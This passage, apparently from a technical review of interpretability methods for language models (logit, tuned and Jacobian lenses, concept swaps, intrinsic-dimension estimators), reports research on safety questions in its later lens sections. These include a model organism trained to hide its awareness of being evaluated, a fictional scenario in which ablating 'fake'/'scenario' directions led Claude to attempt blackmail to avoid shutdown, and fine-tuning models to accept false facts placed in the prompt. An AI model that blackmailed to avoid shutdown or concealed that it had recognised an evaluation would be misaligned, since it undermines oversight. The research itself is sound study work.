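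They therefore tested whether the tuned lens had created the pattern. In one test, they compared each token's average probability in the lens readouts with its average in the final output. The two matched, even in early layers, whereas the plain lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability. However, a lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average output would also pass this test, and its top prediction would always be the same common token.

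They also retrained the lens after reducing the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. This is better evidence, because it counts against the idea that frequent tokens dominate the readouts only because they dominate the loss. But the test doesn't separate the contributions of the hidden state and the lens's constant vector $b_l$, which accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in early layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Feeding the lens an average hidden state would separate them.

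The same problem affects a related result about parts of speech. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", the tuned lens first ranked it top around layer 5 on average. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, this happened closer to layer 20. But a lens that always predicted "the" would be right from the first layer whenever the model's final prediction was "the". The useful comparison is therefore between the tuned lens's success rate and that of a constant guess.

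Gupta and colleagues also ran an intervention that didn't involve a lens. According to the tuned lens, models answering multiple-choice questions first move the valid options to the top of the ranking and then choose among them. To check this, the researchers patched the hidden state from the answering position of a sentiment question into a multiple-choice run at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter after a patch in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in later layers.

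Some switch of this kind is inevitable, because a vector patched in after the last layer determines the model's answer. The layer where the switch happens is more informative, and the tuned lens predicted it well in three of the four models. The prediction was worse for Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top of the readouts. The experiment supports the account of multiple-choice answers, but it doesn't test the frequent-word guesses. One could test whether later layers use those guesses by removing the directions for the most frequent tokens from the early layers and comparing the effect with that of removing random directions.

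### English words for German and Chinese text

Razzhigaev and colleagues charted the layers of Llama 3 8B as it counted from one to seven in German. The middle layers showed mostly English tokens, and the correct German ones emerged gradually in later layers. Wendler and colleagues (2024) had already decoded English-aligned intermediate states from text in other languages.

One explanation is that the model translates the text into English, works on it there and translates the result back. Another is that the middle layers represent concepts in a form shared between languages. The lens can't show this shared form directly because it can only output tokens, and the nearest token will often be English if English dominated the training data. Both explanations therefore predict much the same chart.

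Gurnee and colleagues showed by intervention that such directions can affect the answer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

The swap result rules out the English readouts being an irrelevant by-product, at least for this prompt. It doesn't distinguish translation from shared concepts, since a shared direction for size that lies close to "big" would respond to the same swap. A useful control would repeat the swap with the directions for the French or Spanish words. If those worked equally well, English would have no special role beyond having the nearest tokens.

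Other readouts fit the shared-concept view better. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results during an English conversation, its top lens tokens included both the English word "fake" and the Chinese character for it. We wouldn't expect the Chinese character if the model simply translated everything into English. Nanda also reported Chinese phrases in Qwen's readouts, which suggests that the language of a readout depends on the model's vocabulary and training data. These observations are scattered, but they make "the model thinks in English" a poor summary of the German chart.

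### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens directions on a larger scale. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. If the model was about to say "Soccer", they exchanged the "Soccer" and "Rugby" components of its hidden states. With the two lens vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the intervention is

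$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c),$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two coordinates even if the vectors overlap. Coordinates of 3 for "Soccer" and 0.5 for "Rugby" become 0.5 and 3. Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

The swapped-in item always came from the same category as the item it replaced and from outside the model's ten most likely answers. Across 14 categories, the swapped-in item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. Most of this success is expected, again because of how the lens directions are chosen.

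They therefore built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they took the hidden state just before the model's response to "Tell me about" the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into its best approximation by 16 lens vectors with non-negative weights, and the remainder. The lens part contained 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%, and this effect disappeared when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values throughout the run.

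The remainder is a better control than a random direction because it comes from a real representation of the same concept. But the experiment still measures whether the model says a word, which favours the lens part. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a harder test. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the unspoken "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the correct new answer in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

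Repeating the split on 90 questions of this type gave 61% for the lens part and 28% for the remainder. The remainder therefore mattered much more when the concept was an intermediate step than when the model had to output it. Most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the lens directions eventually, because holding the related lens coordinates fixed reduced it from 28% to 6%.

### Testing whether the model needs a concept

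The swaps show that the lens directions influence answers. To test whether the model depends on them, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not just delete the answer. When they used the widest band of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step dropped to nearly zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected.

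General damage should lower all the scores, so comparing tasks is a useful control, though an imperfect one because tasks with several steps may be more fragile under any disturbance. Another comparison partly avoids this problem by using the same mathematics problems twice. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, as expected if the removed directions held intermediate results. These experiments show that the model needs the strongest lens directions as a group, but not that it needs each word that appears in a chart.

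A model can also use a concept for one task and not for another, even when the readouts look the same. In an experiment with eight passages, the name of the passage's language appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four tasks. For a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The model had information about the language in every case, but it didn't rely on the "Spanish" direction to continue the text.

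Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did arithmetic without writing it out. Gurnee and colleagues told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the readouts changed across the layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last layers, they changed to the rest of "crookedly". In a larger set of trials, the expected concept or result almost never appeared in the readouts unless the model was told to think about it.

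Neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt or the copied sentence, so the readout can't be repeating a word from those texts. Repetition is harder to rule out for concepts that do appear in the prompt, because merely mentioning a concept sometimes raised it in the readouts almost as much as an instruction to concentrate on it.

The copying experiment supports only the claim that the results are decodable, because the copied sentence doesn't let us test whether changing "seven" would change the answer. A calculation with a visible answer provides causal evidence. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the readouts in Claude Opus 4.5 reached 21, 42 and 49 in that order, and activation patching showed that the corresponding layers mattered for the calculation.

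### Has the model settled on its answer before it writes it?

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to estimate when a model had committed to its answer. They counted the model as committed if the probability of the correct answer token was above 0.3 at the end of a step, and compared this with whether the written text had already stated the answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

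The agreement ranged from 91.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a knowledge benchmark to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark. Li and colleagues classified 58% of the detected mismatches as steps in which the model kept writing after its answer had stabilised.

The logit lens was checked against two other methods. One of them, Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model put its contents into words. It agreed with the logit lens on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens didn't. If Patchscopes is taken as the standard, the logit lens therefore seems to miss some commitments rather than produce false ones.

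The tuned lens gave the same verdict as the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four test configurations. But the two lenses use the same unembedding, so they can agree by making the same mistakes. High agreement is also easy to reach when one verdict is much more common. If two unrelated methods each counted 5% of steps as committed, they would agree on 90.5% of steps by chance. Reports of an agreement rate should therefore include the share of steps that each method counts as committed.

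The signal tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as uncommitted. A matched-word control would track the other options as well. The main text also describes the largest category of mismatches by how little the signal changes during a step. That description would include a signal that stays near zero after the answer has appeared in the text, which isn't evidence of early commitment.

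To test whether these steps were necessary, Li and colleagues also replaced the text of those that fell only into this category, and accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the final answer rarely depended on the wording of those steps. The evidence relies on the lens only for choosing which steps to replace.

Their causal check on the lens direction is harder to interpret. They took the answer token's direction $\hat d$ from the unembedding, scaled to length 1, and changed the hidden state to

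$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d.$$

Subtracting $\alpha$ times the component along $\hat d$ removes that component when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha = 10$, the component becomes −9 times its original size, which is a strong push away from the answer instead of a removal. Of the four values tried (1, 3, 5 and 10), the reported result uses the one that changed the answer's probability most. A fair control would select among the same four values in the same way for random directions and for the directions of wrong answers. Even then, only $\alpha = 1$ would test whether the model needs the component.

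### Detecting unspoken evaluation awareness

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Researchers usually look for this recognition by reading the model's written reasoning, which misses cases where the model doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) provides a test case for methods that look inside the model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to include a section sign (§) in its final answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in words.

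They labeled each response by whether it had the sign, then tried to predict the label from hidden states before the sign appeared. For the Jacobian lens, the score was the total probability of words related to evaluation. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with the sign scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results at a position just before the model's reasoning begins.

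| Test set | Anthropic's word list | Extended list, evaluation minus deployment words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The signal ranged from almost none to moderate depending on the choice of words and scoring. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of 22 lens readouts at the best of 11 positions. For comparison, the best linear classifier had a median of 0.661, and Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about hidden states, reached 0.632.

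BBH shows why matched prompts matter. Its prompts all began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could do well on BBH by detecting one word. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detects unspoken awareness.

Part of the failure may lie in the label, because a lens that detected suspicion about an evaluator's intentions would score poorly on this test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of responses normally and 94.3% when the system prompt included a statement that this was an evaluation. Without such a statement, the sign mostly tracked exam-like question formats. It had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions, but −0.09 with its remarks about an evaluator's intentions.

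A lens direction can influence behaviour in one scenario even if it doesn't provide a score that separates tests from ordinary use across many kinds of prompts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They then removed the directions for about 30 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The comparison runs had no ablation, so removing a similar number of unrelated directions would be a useful further control. Still, the large fall in remarks about testing suggests that the ablation had a specific effect.

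### Why an absent word is weak evidence

A chart without any words about suspicion doesn't show that the model has no suspicion. The lens can only display single tokens, and its strongest directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's hidden states, after allowing for what random directions would explain. The rest of the variance may contain information that the model uses but the lens doesn't display.

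Gurnee and colleagues found almost no number words in the readouts when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width. But the model must have kept track of line length, because it broke the lines at about the right place, so the absence of numbers didn't show that it wasn't representing length. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readouts and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed its answer to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines.

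A lens's failure to find a concept is more informative if the same lens finds that concept in a comparable situation where it should be present. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) made several such comparisons in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in the prompt as true, then used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "incorrect", in English and Chinese, while the model answered questions about false statements.

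In the original model, these words were much more common when the prompt contained a false statement. In the fine-tuned model, they were about as rare for false statements as for true ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured the original model on text generated by the fine-tuned one, so different wording can't explain the result. In another model, fine-tuned to believe one false fact, the words reappeared for other false facts, which shows that the lens still worked there.

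Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model, so one alternative explanation remains. Fine-tuning could have moved the representation of falsity to directions that this lens doesn't decode. When false statements appeared outside the tag, the fine-tuned model's readouts contained fewer falsity words than the original model's. This could mean that the model was less sceptical or that the lens had become less sensitive. Sutradhar and Roger say only that the results suggest the model doesn't treat the tagged statements as false. Refitting the lens on the fine-tuned model would help distinguish the two explanations. So would adding a known "false" direction to the model's hidden states and checking whether the lens detects it.

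## Estimating the intrinsic dimension of hidden states

A lens chart needs only one hidden state, but an estimate of intrinsic dimension requires hundreds or thousands. The estimator uses only the distances between them, so an analyst can store the hidden states once and compare several methods later. Which hidden states the analyst stores often matters as much as which method they use.

### Deriving TwoNN

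Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) derived TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It needs two distances for each point, the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so the ball that reaches the first neighbour has a volume proportional to $r_1^d$, and the shell between the two neighbours has a volume proportional to $r_2^d - r_1^d$.

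The derivation assumes that the points lie at random, with a density that stays constant out to the second neighbour. The two volumes are then independent and follow the same exponential distribution, like the waiting times between buses that arrive at random. For two such quantities, the chance that the second is more than $x$ times the first is $1/(1+x)$. If $m = r_2/r_1$, the shell is $m^d - 1$ times as large as the ball. The chance that a point's ratio exceeds $m$ is therefore $m^{-d}$, and the cumulative distribution is

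$$F(m) = 1 - m^{-d}, \qquad m \ge 1.$$

Because the density cancels out, points from crowded and sparse parts of the cloud can go into the same calculation, as long as the density changes little between a point and its second-nearest neighbour.

The formula also implies that the ratios change little from one high dimension to the next. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a line and 1.41 on a sheet, but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.034 in 21. Distinguishing 20 dimensions from 21 means detecting a difference of less than 0.002 in the median ratio, so it's worth computing the distances in at least 32-bit precision.

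### From ratios to an estimate

Taking logarithms turns the distribution into a straight line through the origin with slope $d$:

$$-\log(1 - F(m)) = d \log m.$$

Facco and colleagues estimate the dimension by fitting that line.

1. Find $r_1$ and $r_2$ for each of the $N$ points and calculate $m$.
2. Sort the ratios and give the $i$-th smallest the value $F = i/N$.
3. Leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios.
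4. Plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log m$ for the rest and fit a line through the origin.

The third step protects the fit from outliers. Facco and colleagues tested it on clouds of 2,500 points. On a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined to remove its boundaries, the slope was 14.09 with all points and 13.91 without the largest tenth. On a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, it was 2.01 both times. But on a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, it was 6.05 with all points and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

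Maximum likelihood gives an even simpler estimate. The density of the ratios is $d\,m^{-d-1}$, so the log-likelihood is $N\log d - (d+1)\sum\log m_i$, which is greatest at

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i} \log m_i}.$$

Dropping the largest tenth of the ratios before applying this formula makes the estimate about 34% too high, even on perfect data. Discarding large ratios is safe in the line fit because step 2 calculates $F$ from all the points.

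Suppose a cloud has five points, with ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60.

| $m$ | $\log m$ | $F$ | $-\log(1-F)$ | $-\log(1-F)/\log m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 4.6 |
| 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.4 | 0.511 | 5.4 |
| 1.20 | 0.182 | 0.6 | 0.916 | 5.0 |
| 1.35 | 0.300 | 0.8 | 1.609 | 5.4 |
| 1.60 | 0.470 | 1.0 | infinite | none |

The logarithms of the ratios add up to 1.097, so maximum likelihood gives 5/1.097, or about 4.6. This estimate is too high on average by a factor of $N/(N-1)$. Replacing $N$ with $N-1$ corrects this and gives about 3.6. The line fit has to leave out the last point, whose vertical coordinate is infinite, and gives about 5.3.

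The standard error is roughly $d/\sqrt N$, or about 2 for these five points, so the three results are consistent with one another. With 10,000 points, the correction no longer matters, and an estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 0.2. This figure assumes the ratios are independent, although nearby points share neighbours. It also covers only random error, and in high dimensions the systematic error is much larger.

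The last column of the table is the formula that Razzhigaev and colleagues give for LLM-Microscope, $d \approx -\log(1-F(\mu))/\log\mu$, where $\mu$ is the same ratio. It is the equation of the line, solved for $d$. It gives a different estimate for each point, so a reimplementation also needs a way to combine the estimates, normally the line fit. Janapati and Ji (2024) give the same equation in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*.

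### Using more neighbours

Levina and Bickel proposed an earlier estimator in 2004 that uses the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ from a point $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The formula that Schulte and Rügamer give is equivalent to

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\left(\log T_k - \log T_j\right)}.$$

If the density is constant out to the $k$-th neighbour, the chance that a given closer neighbour lies within a fraction $u$ of that distance is $u^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. When $d$ is higher, the neighbours tend to lie nearer the edge of the ball, so the ratios between their distances are closer to 1.

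The formula gives one estimate per point, and the overall estimate depends on how these are averaged. With $k = 2$, the five ratios above give estimates from 2.1 to 20.5, with a mean of 8.4. Averaging the inverses and inverting the result gives 4.6, the TwoNN estimate. Schulte and Rügamer attribute the usual averaging method to MacKay and Ghahramani. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) average the inverses with $k = 20$.

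A larger $k$ reduces the random error because each point contributes more ratios. But it requires a stronger assumption, because the density must stay constant over a larger ball and any curvature within that ball must be negligible.

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) introduced Gride, the generalized ratios estimator, in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* as an extension of TwoNN that is less sensitive to noise. It uses the ratio of the distance to a point's $2k$-th neighbour to the distance to its $k$-th, where $k$ is the scale. Gride is the same as TwoNN at $k = 1$, but at $k = 32$ it compares the distances to the 64th and 32nd neighbours, so small random displacements of the points matter less.

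If $m$ is this ratio, $m^{-d}$ is the share of the outer ball's volume that lies inside the inner ball. In TwoNN, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In Gride, it follows a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $k$, which is centred on one half and has a standard deviation that falls from 0.29 at $k = 1$ to 0.06 at $k = 32$. A typical ratio in 20 dimensions is therefore 1.035 at every scale, but the ratios vary less at larger scales.

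No formula gives the best $d$ directly for $k$ above 1, so software finds it numerically. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that a closed formula exists if the two neighbours are consecutive, such as the 10th and 11th. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) derives confidence intervals from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak. A flat peak means many dimensions fit the ratios almost equally well.

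Papers define $k$ differently. In the definition above, $k = 16$ refers to the 16th and 32nd neighbours. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) uses $k$ for the farther neighbour, so its $k = 16$ refers to the 8th and 16th.

No single scale is right in every case. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a trade-off between resisting noise and satisfying the assumption of constant density, and proposes choosing the neighbourhood size separately for each point. A simpler approach is to look for a range of scales over which the estimate barely changes. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does this for every model and training checkpoint and lists the chosen scales. Schulte and Rügamer instead averaged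 the estimates at six scales, from the 2nd and 1st neighbours to the 64th and 32nd. They also plotted the curve for each scale, which shows any disagreement between scales that the average alone would hide.

### Linear measures on a curved sheet

Linear measures start from PCA instead of neighbour distances. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Three summaries are common:

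- The PCA threshold is the smallest number of directions that together cover a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%.
- The participation ratio is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$.
- Spectral entropy is $S = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, and $e^S$ converts it into an effective number of directions.

If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the last two both give exactly 10, while a 90% threshold gives 9.

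A rolled sheet of paper shows how these measures differ from TwoNN. Suppose two opposite edges of the sheet just meet to form a tube, and points are spread evenly over it. The intrinsic dimension is 2 whatever the tube's height.

| Height of the tube | 90% PCA threshold | Participation ratio | $e^S$ | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times the radius | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 4.9 times the radius | 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2 |
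| 24.5 times the radius | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2 |

The linear measures depend on the tube's proportions, so the participation ratio of 2.0 in the second row is a coincidence. TwoNN would give about 2 for all three tubes if the spacing between points were much smaller than the tube's width. With only a few points on the tallest tube, neighbours would mostly lie above or below each other, and TwoNN would also give about 1.

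Linear measures estimate how many directions carry substantial variance. This may matter more than how the surface containing the hidden states curves if later layers respond to particular directions. Linear measures are also less sensitive to tiny errors in individual distances. But $N$ centred points can span at most $N-1$ directions, so the participation ratio of 100 hidden states can't exceed 99 for any model.

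Schulte and Rügamer calculate the entropy from the eigenvalues, which are proportional to the variances. They distinguish this from effective rank, which uses the singular values, the square roots of those eigenvalues. For the second tube, the effective rank is 2.8, while the eigenvalue version gives 2.4.

### Which hidden states to collect

The most common choice of data points is the hidden state at the last position of each of many prompts. Each point then stands for a whole prompt, so the estimate describes how the model's hidden states vary from one prompt to another.

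In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sequences of 100 words from Wikitext and divided them into five non-overlapping splits of 10,000. The sequences start at the beginning of a sentence but can end in the middle of one, so the last word can be any part of speech. They ran TwoNN on each layer of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The estimates varied so little across the five splits that the error bars are almost invisible.

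Janapati and Ji used prompts for specific tasks, such as classifying news or answering multiple-choice questions. They collected the hidden state at the last position of 5,000 prompts per dataset, a number they chose to keep TwoNN stable. In some experiments, the prompts also contained worked examples, and the same example could appear in different prompts. This might make the hidden states artificially similar, so they repeated the measurement on three datasets without reusing examples. As the number of examples per prompt increased, the estimate followed the same trend as before.

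Taking every position of one prompt gives a very different cloud, which shows how tokens vary within a single context but not how prompts differ. Schulte and Rügamer report that the average cosine similarity between the last positions of different prompts stayed roughly level across Llama's layers. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) found that similarity between tokens of the same prompt rose from layer to layer, which Schulte and Rügamer attribute to the shared context. A prompt of 500 tokens also gives only 500 points, so an estimate of 20 has a standard error of about 0.9 before allowing for the dependence between positions. The first few positions can be outliers.

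A third option is to average the hidden states over all positions of each prompt. Each point then represents the general content of a text and depends less on its last word. Averaging 100 positions shrinks variation that is independent from token to token by a factor of 10, but preserves whatever the positions share. Shorter prompts keep more of the independent variation, so a difference in dimension between two datasets may partly be due to a difference in prompt length.

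Finally, one can collect hidden states while the model generates text. Zhang and colleagues had models answer 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and stored the hidden state at the last position at each generation step, for up to 30 tokens per answer. This gives at most 1,500 points per layer. The points form 50 sequences, one per answer, and a state's nearest neighbours may come from a few tokens earlier in the same answer or from similar steps in other answers. With $k = 20$, all of a state's neighbours could come from one answer. Zhang and colleagues report a dip in dimension in the middle layers, where Baroni and colleagues report a peak, and one possible reason is that their point clouds differ.

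| Set-up | Hidden states | Points per estimate | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last position of Wikitext prompts | 10,000 | Gride, average of six scales |
| Baroni and colleagues, general text | Last position of 100-word sequences | 10,000, in five splits | TwoNN |
| Baroni and colleagues, ambiguous sentences | Last position of sentences averaging 13 words | 2,176, in five splits | TwoNN |
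| Janapati and Ji | Last position of task prompts | 5,000 | TwoNN |
| Osman and colleagues | A chosen word that ends a passage of up to four sentences | 10,000, in four partitions | Gride at six scales |
| Zhang and colleagues | Current last position during generation | Up to 1,500 | Levina-Bickel, $k = 20$ |

Sample size affects the value of an estimate as well as its precision, so the clouds being compared should have equal numbers of points. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their ambiguous sentences had relatively low estimates partly because those datasets were smaller. They therefore compare the shapes of the curves and the contrast between matched sentences, not the absolute values across datasets.

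### Repeated words and duplicate points

At the embedding layer, prompts that end in the same token usually have the same vector at the last position. (GPT-2 is an exception if the prompts differ in length, because it adds a vector for the position.) The distance to the nearest neighbour is then zero, and the ratio is infinite or undefined. If all the prompts come from a template that ends in "Answer:", all the points at this layer coincide.

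The problem can be severe even in carefully designed data. In one of Baroni and colleagues' datasets, which contains sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting…", every sentence ends in one of 65 verbs. If each verb is a single token, 10,000 such sentences have at most 65 different vectors at the last position of the embedding layer.

It is best to count the distinct vectors before estimating anything, then either remove the duplicates or leave out the embedding layer. Adding a little random noise to separate the duplicates is a poor solution, because nearest neighbours would then differ only by the noise, and the estimate would reflect the noise instead of the model.

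Repeated words still affect the estimate in later layers, where their vectors are no longer identical. Osman and colleagues first compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using Gride on 10,000 hidden states of each. Nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When the researchers used 25 words from each class, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

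To find the cause, they built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each. Every passage ends in a noun, and the number of different nouns in a dataset ranges from 1 to 10,000. Hidden states of the same word tend to cluster, even when the contexts differ. If a dataset contains 400 occurrences of each noun and the estimator uses neighbours only up to the 16th, all the neighbours can be occurrences of the same noun. The estimate then describes how one word varies with its context. If each noun occurs only twice, nearly all the neighbours are other nouns, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged.

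With $N$ points, $w$ different words and $k$ for the farther neighbour, the change begins at

$$w = \frac{N}{k}.$$

For 10,000 points, the predicted turning point is 625 different words at $k = 16$ and about 20 at $k = 512$. As the number of different words increased, the estimate fell until this point, then rose up to a ceiling. The estimate turned where predicted in all eight models tested, and also with the Levina-Bickel estimator.

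In Baroni and colleagues' 10,000 verb-final sentences, each verb ends about 154 sentences. TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so the estimate probably describes the contexts around each verb more than the differences between verbs. This doesn't undermine their main comparison, because the two types of sentence end in the same verbs, but it complicates comparisons with their general Wikitext sequences, whose last words vary much more.

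Even ordinary text mixes the two cases. About 6% of English words are "the", so around 600 of 10,000 randomly cut sequences would end in it, while many rare words would appear once. Osman and colleagues suggest checking directly by calculating the share of each point's neighbours that end in the same word. In their data, this share was close to 1 in early and middle layers. In the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied datasets, so the rule is less exact there.

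### Coordinates, centring and distance

A few coordinates of a hidden state can vary far more than the rest, as Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia 12B. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, all independent. The first then accounts for 71% of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 2. Without that coordinate, the ratio would be 4,095. It also accounts for 71% of the average squared distance between points, so it strongly influences which points count as neighbours. Running the estimate with and without such coordinates shows how much the result depends on them. Another option is to divide every coordinate by its standard deviation, but this magnifies coordinates that barely vary and may be mostly noise.

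**Centring** the hidden states, by subtracting their average from each one, doesn't change the distances between them, so it has no effect on TwoNN, Levina-Bickel or Gride with Euclidean distance. It has a large effect on linear measures. In Pythia-6.9B, Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 between the last hidden states of different prompts. If the vectors have similar lengths, a single shared direction accounts for about 80% of their squared length. Without centring, the participation ratio could be no higher than about 1.6, regardless of how the states vary around their average. Schulte and Rügamer centred the states before calculating the entropy.

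Euclidean distance is the usual metric for estimating intrinsic dimension. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors, which is reasonable if only their directions matter, but using one minus the cosine as the distance makes TwoNN return exactly half the dimension it should. For vectors of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the *squared* Euclidean distance, so the distance ratios are squared and their logarithms double. Scaling each vector to length 1 and then using Euclidean distance avoids this. The same error occurs if a library returns squared distances to save time.

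Two sensible distance metrics can give somewhat different estimates of intrinsic dimension. Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension of a set of 9,512 shapes of a small RNA molecule using two unrelated metrics and got about 9.5 and 8.5.

Some libraries apply the final norm to the last hidden state they return but not to the others. This can change the dimension estimate, because the norm rescales each vector by a different amount and then multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. Multiplying every vector by the same number would not change the estimate, since the ratios between distances would stay the same. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average length of the hidden states rose sharply at the last layer in Llama and Mistral and dropped sharply in Pythia, and they left this layer out of most of their main plots. Capturing the state before the norm makes the last layer comparable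 with the others.

### Why high dimensions come out too low

Neighbour-based estimators underestimate high intrinsic dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and Levina-Bickel on artificial data, using 20 datasets for each dimension, with 5,000 points drawn uniformly from a ball of that dimension. Both estimators gave values that were too low, and the error grew drastically with the true dimension. Changing the number of neighbours in Levina-Bickel didn't remove the error. When they kept the true dimension at 50 and changed only the ambient dimension (the number of coordinates), the estimates stayed almost the same, so the 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state don't cause the underestimation by themselves.

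The estimate is too low in high dimensions because even the nearest neighbours are far away. If 5,000 points are spread uniformly through a 50-dimensional ball, a smaller ball around the centre needs 84% of the full radius to contain one point on average. In two dimensions, it needs only 1.4%. More than 99% of the points in the 50-dimensional ball also lie in the outer tenth of its radius. A neighbourhood around such a point soon extends beyond the cloud, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the formula assumes, which makes the distance ratios larger and lowers the estimate.

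Facco and colleagues write that boundaries made TwoNN overestimate the dimension of cubes and Gaussian clouds. But they also describe estimates on artificial data that rise slowly as the number of points increases, which fits underestimation better.

More data helps very little. With 500,000 points instead of 5,000, the smaller ball in 50 dimensions would still need 77% of the full radius. Many papers therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, but a lower bound is useful for comparing layers only if it's too low by a consistent amount. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the error isn't consistent, using a proof that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next.

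### Checking an estimate

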